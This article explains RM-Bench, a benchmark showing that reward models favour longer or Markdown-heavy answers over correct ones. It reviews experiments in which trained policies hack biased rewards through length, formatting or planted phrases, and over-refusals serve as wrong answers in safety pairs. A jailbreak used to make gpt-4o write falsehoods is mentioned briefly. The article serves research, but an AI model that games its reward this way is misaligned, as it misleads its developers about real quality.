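# Yantao Liu's RM-Bench findings and what they imply for RLHF and reward hacking

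## What RM-Bench tested and what it found

RM-Bench is a benchmark for reward models, the scoring models that developers use to train language models from human preferences. Yantao Liu, Zijun Yao and colleagues at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology posted the paper in October 2024 and presented it as an oral paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of answers, one right and one slightly wrong, and varied how long and how heavily formatted each answer was. Many models missed the error, and many gave the wrong answer the higher score when it was longer or more heavily formatted.

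### Reward models and their uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, begins with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the better one. This gives a preference pair: a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. A reward model r takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs a score. They then adjust it to make the following quantity, the pairwise logistic loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

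loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which this is the probability that a judge picks y⁺. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) also uses this model. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2 points.

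The loss doesn't depend on why the judge preferred y⁺. Rewarding any feature that tends to accompany the winning response will lower the loss, whether or not the judge cared about that feature. Length is one such feature. Wang and colleagues cite counts from several open preference datasets in which judges chose the longer response 56 to 63% of the time.

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. In the usual form of RLHF, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also adopts, the policy π should earn a high reward without straying far from a fixed starting model π_ref:

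maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

Several algorithms optimize for this goal or something close to it. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the policy writes responses and the reward model scores them. PPO then adjusts the policy in small steps, making responses more likely if they scored higher than a second network predicted. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the second network's prediction with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt.

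DPO (direct preference optimization) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with the same logistic loss, using β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) in place of the reward. That expression still works as a score after training, so Liu and colleagues could test chat models trained with DPO alongside ordinary reward models. Best-of-N involves no training. The policy writes N responses, and the user keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N optimizes harder against the reward model because the search is more likely to find responses with unusually high scores.

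Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score on an imperfect reward without improving at what the designers wanted to measure, or while getting worse at it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces both long-windedness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) to the same process, in which the reward model learns an association from the preference data and the policy amplifies it. If a reward model rewards length regardless of content, a policy can easily raise its score by writing longer responses that are no better.

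### Why the authors distrusted earlier tests

The best-known earlier test, *RewardBench* (2025), had circulated as a preprint since March 2024. Liu and colleagues objected that, to save money, the builders of such tests often took the better response in each pair from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. These responses differ in many ways, so a reward model can rank them correctly just by recognizing the strong model's style.

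*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) outlines how RewardBench's builders made its chat pairs. They took two models with very different win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat test, marked the stronger model's response as chosen, and checked the ranking by hand. The math pairs had a more obvious formatting difference. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the chosen responses put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could learn to pick the chosen response by its format without knowing any algebra.

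The objection does not apply to all of RewardBench, though. RewardBench was also designed to include pairs with a small, checkable flaw, and its code pairs compare correct programs with buggy ones. RM-Bench added a single writer for most of the pairs and deliberate control of style.

### How the authors built the pairs

OpenAI's gpt-4o wrote nearly all the responses. The way in which the authors obtained a wrong one depended on the domain.

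For chat, RM-Bench started with AlpacaEval prompts and removed 286 that had nothing to do with facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?", leaving 519. The researchers had gpt-4o answer each prompt and then insert a factual error into its own answer. Because gpt-4o tends to resist writing falsehoods, they used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt with 23 examples of a true sentence and a corrupted version of it, such as one that gives the human knee a third cruciate ligament. Human annotators checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained the error. RM-Bench dropped any prompt that failed either check.

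For code and math, the authors sampled several gpt-4o answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, so they didn't need to insert errors. They checked the code with unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and the math against known final answers.

In 157 of the safety cases, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, like a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response helps, and the wrong one is a refusal that gpt-4o wrote under instructions to be over-cautious. In the other 284 cases, the prompt is harmful and the correct response refuses. The harmful responses came from another model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. These pairs therefore compare responses from different models, a mismatch the paper itself criticizes, and their errors are not subtle.

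A code problem shows what a subtle error looks like. The prompt asks for a Python function, closest_integer, that takes a number written as text and returns the nearest integer. Numbers exactly halfway between two integers must round away from zero, so "14.5" should give 15. The correct response tests for the halfway case and adds or subtracts 0.5 before cutting off the fraction. The wrong response calls Python's built-in round function, and its longer versions incorrectly state that round takes halves away from zero, as the task requires. Python actually rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 14.5 becomes 14. The function still works for 14.2, 14.7 and even 13.5, so a programmer who had forgotten how round treats halves would probably miss the error.

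Finally, RM-Bench includes three versions of every response. The first is gpt-4o's default output, which is detailed and full of Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and bullet points. The second is a detailed plain-text version, which gpt-4o made by removing the formatting without changing the content. The third is a concise summary of the second, also written by gpt-4o.

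### From nine comparisons to three scores

Three versions of the correct response against three of the wrong one make nine comparisons for each prompt. Each comparison belongs to one of three groups:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

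Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are the shares of comparisons in each group where the reward model scores the correct response higher. The scoring code in *RM-Bench*, the project's repository from the Tsinghua group THU-KEG, counts a tie as a miss. The problem and the error are meant to stay the same across all nine cells, so any difference between a reward model's Easy and Hard scores should come from style.

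As a simplification, suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a bonus c for being right, a bonus s for each step up in style, and some symmetric noise. The correct response then leads by c on a Normal pair. When the two responses are one style step apart, it leads by c + s on an Easy pair and by c − s on a Hard pair. If c and s were both zero, the reward model would score 50% on all three. Hard accuracy can fall far below 50% only if s is larger than c, so a failure to recognize correct answers is not enough on its own. If c is zero and s is large, Easy accuracy approaches 100%, Hard accuracy approaches zero, and Normal accuracy stays at 50%.

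### The 2024 scores

The scores below date from 2024, and reward models have improved a great deal since. THU-KEG later listed 80.2% Hard accuracy for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 when used as a judge. In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the best average score.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
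| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, fitted to Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

The figure of 46.6% has caused some confusion. In the abstract, which also appears in the conference programme, Liu and colleagues write that state-of-the-art models reach "an average performance of only 46.6%" under style interference. This reads like an average over many reward models, or like a ceiling that none of them broke. It is neither. It is the Hard accuracy of one reward model, Skywork's, averaged over the four domains. Seven of the top 20 reward models scored above 50% on Hard, Nemotron among them. (The mean Hard accuracy of the top 20 happens to be 46.0%, so the misreading lands near the truth by luck.)

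On its own, 46.6% would also say little about style bias, since it is close to a coin flip. Skywork's scores by domain say much more:

| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Math | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.4 | 93.4 | 89.6 |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.2 |

The safety domain raises the overall score, which makes style bias look milder than it was in the domains where the errors were subtle. Across chat, math and code, Skywork's Hard accuracy averages 31%, so it scored the more elaborately styled wrong answer above the plainer right one in more than two thirds of comparisons. Without safety, only one of the top 20 reward models, SOLAR, still averages above 50% on Hard.

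The Normal column supports the other finding, that reward models overlook small errors even when style gives no misleading cue. Skywork ranked 56.9% of the Normal code pairs correctly. Nemotron did best of all the reward models in the paper's code results, with 60.5%. The closest_integer pair is typical of the code pairs they had to rank.

The bottom two rows of the first table show that the bias can run in either direction. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, and a reward model fitted to its 2023 votes scored answers almost entirely on style. Its Easy and Hard accuracies sum to 102.5%, and its Normal accuracy is 54.2%, much as the simple sum above predicts for a reward model with almost no bonus for being right. On the harmful prompts its Hard accuracy was 8.3%, meaning that a harmful answer in a richer style outscored a plainer refusal about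 eleven times out of twelve.

SOLAR, a chat model from Upstage, did better on Hard than on Easy. Its style bonus was negative, which gave a plain wrong answer an advantage over a detailed right one. A high Hard score alone therefore doesn't prove good judgment. Checking whether a reward model is indifferent to style requires comparing all three scores.

The direction of a model's style bias seems to come largely from its preference data. RM-Bench tested four DPO models trained from Tulu 2 13B on different preference datasets. The one trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 53.6% on Easy and 69.6% on Hard, while the one trained on Nectar scored 86.7% and 25.4%. The models trained on StackExchange and Chatbot Arena data had results closer to Nectar's. The training method also matters. An ordinary reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored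 69.2% on Easy and 49.7% on Hard, the opposite bias from the DPO model trained on the same data.

### How far to trust the pairs

The most serious weakness is in the concise versions. In chat, the average concise correct response has 40 tokens (word pieces), while the detailed wrong one has 406 and the wrong one with Markdown has 489. Responses that short leave out information, sometimes including the answer itself. In one pair that Land and Bikel examined, the prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The "correct" concise response only restates the task in one sentence, with no code, while the "wrong" response contains a working program. A reward model that scores the "wrong" response higher in this case is not showing style bias.

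Land and Bikel estimated how common such cases are. They ran 114 models on RM-Bench and six other benchmarks, and flagged an item when stronger models disagreed with its label more often than weaker ones. The method flagged 32% of the chat Hard pairs it could analyze. A flag does not prove an error, but across all the benchmarks about four in five flagged items turned out to have a wrong or debatable label.

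This considerably weakens the chat result, making chat the weakest case for style bias. If every flagged chat label were wrong, and Skywork had lost a point on each, its Hard accuracy on the remaining pairs would be around 50% instead of 34%, still far below its 80% on Normal pairs. The case is strongest in math, where Skywork did worst of all and mislabeling doesn't explain the result, since Land and Bikel flagged only 3% of the Hard pairs. The concise math responses are also about 320 tokens long, which is enough for a full solution. Code falls in between, with 12% of Hard pairs flagged, partly because some buggy programs passed the unit tests. The richest code responses are only about a third longer than the concise ones, yet Skywork's accuracy still fell by 26 points from Normal to Hard.

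In chat, the "same style" responses also match only approximately, because the wrong ones are longer. Detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens against 351 for correct ones, and the Markdown versions average 489 against 423. A reward model that favors longer responses therefore loses some accuracy even on Normal pairs, where the loss looks like a failure to detect the error. Math and code don't have this problem because their correct and wrong responses match in length to within a few percent.

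RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues mention a reward model that strongly favored code without explanation, and they suspect that stock phrases such as "think step by step" may also earn reward. A reward model could do well on all three scores and still have such biases.

The paper reports 183 chat prompts in its text but 129 in its table of statistics. The published chat scores fit the larger number. Skywork's 33.88% is 186 correct out of 549 comparisons (three for each of 183 prompts), and no whole number of correct comparisons gives that percentage with 129 prompts. The version that Land and Bikel tested had between 360 and 375 chat pairs at each level of difficulty, which fits 129. The 2024 chat scores and later ones therefore probably come from different sets of prompts, so small differences between them mean little.

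## Whether biased rewards make policies longer instead of more correct

Liu and colleagues scored reward models on fixed pairs of answers. They did not run an experiment in which a policy hacked its reward. They concluded that many reward models are "more akin to style preference models" and that these models may mislead a policy in math and code. In their introduction, "hacking" refers to reward models that pass a benchmark by recognizing a strong model's style.

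In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than RM-Bench does. Citing earlier work, they write that style biases are "readily exploited by the policies trained against them", and they add that this plausibly contributes to the stylistic tics of frontier models. They also call style a litmus test for alignment, since developers who can't control something as trivial as formatting have little reason to expect to control anything more consequential. Failing that test is more informative than passing it, because a developer could pass by counting words and asterisks, and honesty can't be measured that way. Even a failure is ambiguous, since some developers may keep the formatting because users like it.

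### The argument and its mechanism

Getting from RM-Bench to reward hacking takes four premises:

1. Reward models give extra points for length and formatting, whether or not the content is right.
2. They give few extra points for being right when the error is subtle.
3. Training moves the policy toward whatever raises the reward, and a policy can change its style more easily than it can become right more often.
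4. People did not want the added length and formatting for their own sake.

RM-Bench supports the first two premises for the reward models of 2024. The premise about training needs evidence from policies, which takes up most of this section. The premise about what people want is less certain. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared answer lengths across about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Preferred answers also contained bold type and lists more often. Some of this may be a real preference for detail, and a policy that satisfies it isn't reward hacking. A policy that writes longer answers is hacking the reward only if those answers are no better than shorter ones, or are worse.

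The mathematics of the KL penalty shows how a style bonus reaches the policy. The objective described earlier, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the objective gives β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales.

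Liu and colleagues open their paper with an example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, received 4.48. A wrong answer that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" received 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, compared with a difference of 0.01 between the correct answer and the original wrong one.

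We can add a hypothetical fourth answer that is correct and longer, with a reward of 4.67. We assume that the policy starts equally likely to give any of the available answers and that β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Best policy, four answers | Best policy, no long correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 4.48 | 6.8% | 12.6% |
| Wrong, short | 4.47 | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Wrong, long | 4.66 | 41.3% | 76.1% |
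| Correct, long (hypothetical) | 4.67 | 45.7% | not available |

With all four answers available, the policy's share of long answers rises from 50% to about 87%, while its share of correct answers rises only from 50% to about 52.5%. Without the fourth answer, the share of correct answers falls from 33% to about 13%.

In the first case, the length bonus doesn't reduce accuracy because right and wrong answers can both get it. The bonus cancels out, so the odds of a correct answer still grow by a factor of exp(0.01/0.1), as they would without it. Style bias therefore makes answers longer, and it reduces accuracy when the policy can't easily be both long and right, as with a model that can state a fact in one sentence but makes mistakes when it elaborates.

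A weaker penalty strengthens both effects. At β = 0.05, the correct share would be 55% with four answers and under 3% with three. Some of the training runs described below used no KL penalty, and others used coefficients from 0.01 to 0.12. Reward models also differ in scale, so the effective strength of a given β depends on the reward model.

The formula gives the end point of training, but real runs stop before reaching it. An algorithm such as PPO can also only reinforce responses it has sampled, so a bonus for something the policy almost never writes may have little effect for a long time.

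### RM-Bench's own test on policies

Liu and colleagues compared four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series with the policies trained on them. Each reward model was fitted to 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset (HH-RLHF, StackExchange, Chatbot Arena or Nectar) and had a matching policy, trained by PPO with the same data and settings.

RM-Bench compared each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto with and without a statistical correction for length and Markdown. Arena-Hard-Auto is a set of difficult chat prompts on which another language model judges the answers. The higher a reward model's Hard accuracy on chat, the less its policy's score depended on style. The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval, where the correction covers only length.

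This is the paper's most direct evidence that style bias passes from a reward model to its policy, but it covers only four training datasets and doesn't measure correctness. A policy can use style to score better with a judge while staying as accurate as before, as in the four-answer version of the cat example.

The other comparison did involve correctness. RM-Bench tested the policies on math and reasoning, code, and safety, and measured how much each one's scores had changed from those of Tulu 2 13B, the model it started from. It correlated these changes with the reward models' Hard accuracy for math and safety, but with their Normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that models tend to write code answers in a consistent Markdown style anyway. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

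Those p-values are consistent with twelve data points, one for each of four reward models in three task areas. The points are not independent, because each reward model supplies three of them. Even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.55 would run from roughly −0.03 to 0.85, and RewardBench's interval would overlap most of that range. Using a different accuracy measure for code also left some room to find a better fit. The result is encouraging for RM-Bench, but it can't establish that RM-Bench predicts policies better than RewardBench does.

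RM-Bench warns that the correlation may not hold for other base models, training algorithms or settings. Its four policies all used the same ones, while developers of large models often mix several training methods.

### Whether accuracy predicts policy quality

A more general objection is that a reward model's accuracy on any fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to the policy it will produce. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 chat model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the "true" reward, standing in for real human preferences, and measured how well policies optimized on the other nine satisfied it.

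Reward model accuracy correlated with the outcome at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty. The paper describes this relationship as weak. The correlations look moderate, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. Stronger best-of-N selection did almost no damage under one choice of true reward, but under another, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy reward model.

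Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a sharper split between the two uses of a reward model. Across 113 reward models, scores on their new benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. They then trained policies by PPO on 17 reward models, starting from a Tulu 3 model that averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. Since they also ran RM-Bench on the 17, their results test it directly:

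| Reward models used in PPO | RM-Bench average | Policy's average on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones built on Tulu 3 models | 65.9 to 69.1 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three poor ones built on Tulu 3 | 33.1 to 56.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3 with only Skywork's preference data | 66.1 to 67.3 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.1 to 71.2 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The three reward models with the highest RM-Bench scores barely improved the policy, even though they were also the three best at picking good answers in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models coming from a different line of models than the policy. Among the nine good reward models that shared the policy's line, the one with the lowest RM-Bench score produced the best policy. Very bad reward models did produce bad policies, so it seems that PPO needs a reward model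 with some minimum accuracy, but that higher accuracy beyond that doesn't predict a better policy.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a reward model for PPO by its RM-Bench average. It weakens the argument about style much less, because that argument depends on what a reward model's errors have in common, and an average measures only how frequent they are. Suppose two reward models each rank 70% of pairs correctly, one with random errors and the other with errors that all favor the longer answer. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second can be exploited simply by writing longer answers. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their experiment wasn't designed to produce errors of that kind. Malik and colleagues' nine-task average does not isolate length or formatting.

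Two of Wen and colleagues' other findings support RM-Bench's approach. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test pairs compared very good responses with middling ones, presumably because training pushes the policy toward the top of the range. RM-Bench's pairs are roughly of this kind, since the wrong answers are otherwise strong ones with subtle errors. Wen and colleagues also found that taking the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently improve the prediction, so it is less worrying that gpt-4o wrote most of RM-Bench's answers.

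### Training on biased rewards

The most direct evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained policies on biased rewards and looked at what changed. They did this a year before RM-Bench, with 7-billion-parameter Llama models that are now far out of date. They ran PPO on three datasets: web question answering (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic dialogues (RLCD). The preference data leaned only mildly toward longer responses, but the resulting rewards correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 across several answers to the same prompt.

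To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and compared rewards within each range before and after training. Any gain within a range could not come from a shift to longer answers.

| Dataset | Average tokens before PPO | After PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53% |
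| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Stack Exchange answers had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, as the formula predicts, but hardly changed length on the other two datasets.

The next experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting policies to the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time. Ordinary PPO with the learned reward models had scored 58%, 58% and 63%. So, as far as these judges could tell, the learned reward models added almost nothing over the length formula.

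Length does not fully explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens but did better than choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model, which averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy toward more descriptive writing, so some of the added length may have been useful. None of these results measured whether the answers were correct.

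Zhang and colleagues traced a formatting bias from the preference data to the policy. They removed every example with bold type or lists from a dataset, then added back a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred. On test pairs that differed only in formatting, a reward model trained on the cleaned data chose the bold version 57.5% of the time. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, that figure rose to 88%. Adding the same number of list pairs raised the preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

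The policies picked up these preferences. Zhang and colleagues first trained Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model with DPO on its own answers, ranked by each of four reward models. All four policies used more bold type and lists than before, even the one whose reward model was trained on cleaned data. They then started from a version of Llama 3 that used much less formatting, and compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds on 20,000 each. After the first round of 20,000, the policy already used about as much formatting as the one trained on all 60,000, and the later rounds increased it further. PPO also increased formatting more than single-round DPO did. In both PPO and multi-round DPO, the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, so it can build on whatever scored well before. However, the main comparison measures only how many answers contain bold type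 or lists, so it doesn't show whether the answers became more correct.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on quality. In rubric-based training, a language model grades each answer against written criteria, and the grade serves as the reward. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer showed one chosen feature: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise, or a specific structure. This let them track the grade with and without the bonus. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

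Six of the eight policies hacked the reward, meaning that the total reward kept rising while the grade without the bonus stalled or fell. The other two policies were given a bonus for blessing phrases on VerInstruct and for the set structure on HealthBench. In those runs the feature never became common, perhaps because the policy so rarely produced it. In five of the six hacked runs, the feature spread fast once the policy had found it. In the sixth, the set structure on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked for each feature, the untrained model produced the set structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

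Tests of ability showed the cost. The runs without a planted bonus serve as the control:

| Training | VerInstruct policies on IFBench, a test of following instructions | HealthBench policies on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for structure | 27.3 | no hacking |
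| Bonus for blessing phrases | no hacking | 43.2 |

Each of the three hacked policies did worse than its control. On IFBench, all three fell below the untrained model. On HealthBench, two still improved slightly on their starting point, so a biased reward can slow learning without reversing it.

These bonuses were artificial, and a flat 0.5 for a single phrase is probably cruder than anything a reward model learns by accident. Policies exploited the set structure least, and it was the feature closest to RM-Bench's Markdown. That is only slightly reassuring, because the structure was hard for a small model to produce, whereas Llama 3's chat model already used bold type and lists heavily before Zhang and colleagues trained it. Longer responses are even easier to produce than Markdown.

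None of these experiments traced a deployed model's habits to its reward. Zhang and colleagues' two starting models suggest a link, since Meta's chat model, which had preference training, used far more formatting than the version with only supervised training. But the two also learned from different data, and either the example answers or a real demand from users could account for some of the difference. To isolate the reward model's effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the bias in the reward. Until someone does that for a deployed system, the link between reward bias and the system's stylistic habits remains an inference, which Wang and colleagues qualify with "plausibly" in their introduction.

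## Methods for removing style bias from reward models

In the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether a multi-objective reward model could reduce style bias. Such a model gives each response several scores, so a developer could in principle keep the score for correctness and ignore the one for verbosity. They ran Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which produces both scores, on the concise and detailed plain-text responses and plotted one score against the other. Safety was the only domain where right answers got higher correctness scores than wrong ones at either length, and right and wrong responses differ greatly there. In math and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, and Nemotron's average accuracy was about 60%. Ignoring verbosity can't help much in those domains because the correctness score barely reflects correctness.

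The simple sum used earlier gives an answer a bonus c for being right and a bonus s for style. Shrinking s lowers Easy accuracy, raises Hard accuracy and doesn't change Normal accuracy, until all three are equal at s = 0. A method that only removes style bias can therefore raise Hard accuracy to about the level of Normal accuracy. If Hard accuracy rises above Normal accuracy, the method has overcorrected, and the reward model now scores plain answers higher for their style. Increasing c raises all three accuracies.

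### Changing the preference data

The biggest improvement on RM-Bench came from better data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million for training.

The researchers worked in two stages. In the first, human annotators checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims, and for code they had a language model run the program. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it ranked wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labeled these new pairs, with human-labeled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human labor. Reward models from the first stage screened the remaining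 millions of pairs, and language models relabeled those whose labels conflicted with the best reward model's ranking.

The table compares the results with those of the 2024 Skywork reward model:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
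| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, experimental 40M version | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

Hard accuracy rose by 40 points between the two 8B Llama models, but Normal accuracy also rose by 20 and Easy by 8. In the simple sum, c grew. The data can't fully explain the gain, because the Qwen3 8B model was trained on the same 26 million pairs and scored 16 points lower on Hard.

Smaller experiments suggest that careful checking mattered more than the amount of data. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. In a test of one curation round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score over several benchmarks, while human curation added 2.3. In a separate comparison of annotation methods, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average from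 71.0 to 71.4, while annotators with the full protocol, including search and other tools, raised it to 74.2. These results would fit with quick human judgments often missing the same subtle errors as reward models.

*RRM* (2024) adds training pairs instead of filtering them. According to *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), it compares responses to a prompt with random responses to other prompts. An off-topic response can be just as long and well formatted as an on-topic one, so relevance predicts the winner in these pairs and style doesn't. *RRM* found that this improved the reward model's test accuracy and produced better policies, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* also found the approach effective. But an off-topic answer is about the easiest kind of bad answer to notice, so there is little reason to expect these pairs to teach a reward model to catch subtle errors,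 such as the claim that Python rounds 14.5 up.

### Reweighting the data

Wang and colleagues' method, patterning, keeps the existing pairs and changes how much each one counts. They applied it to a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and trained on 74,508 pairs from Skywork's 2024 dataset. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the reward model normally.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of it that still fit the training data well, by adding noise to its parameters during further training.
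3. Measure each version's loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons.
4. Calculate how these losses vary together. If versions with a lower loss on a certain training pair also tend to have a lower Hard loss, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.
5. Choose the desired changes in the three benchmark losses, and solve for the smallest change in the weights that should produce them.
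6. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

The quantity in step 4 is called a susceptibility. For benchmark loss φ_i and training pair j with loss ℓ_j, it is

χ_ij = −Cov( φ_i, ℓ_j − L )

where L is the average training loss and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. The weight of pair j is then

ρ_j = 1 + α · (χ⁺ d)_j

Here d is the list of desired changes, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix, and α sets the strength. Wang and colleagues chose d = (2, −1, −2) to raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses. For the 5.3% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses. The formula assumes small changes, but these were large, so the theory justifies only the direction of the reweighting. Experiments showed that it still worked at this strength.

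Averaged over five training runs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on Hard pairs, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on Easy pairs and from 70.6% to 69.1% on Normal pairs. The target also included a lower loss on Normal pairs, but the reward model did not get better at ranking them.

The improvement was also very uneven. Chat Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, the largest gain of any domain, but RM-Bench's labels are least reliable for chat. Math rose from 21.4% to 35.2%, while code hardly changed, going from 29.1% to 29.4%. The weights responded mainly to length. Among pairs of similar length, Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between the weights and formatting.

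As a serious side effect, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless prompts that sound alarming, where the wrong response is a refusal. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was similar training pairs, in which a long helpful answer beats a short refusal. They found 2,112 pairs where the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and more than a quarter had their labels swapped, so that training rewarded the refusal. Resetting these weights to 1 and retraining cut the drop in Easy accuracy from 44 points to 13, while the overall gain in Hard accuracy held at 14.6 points.

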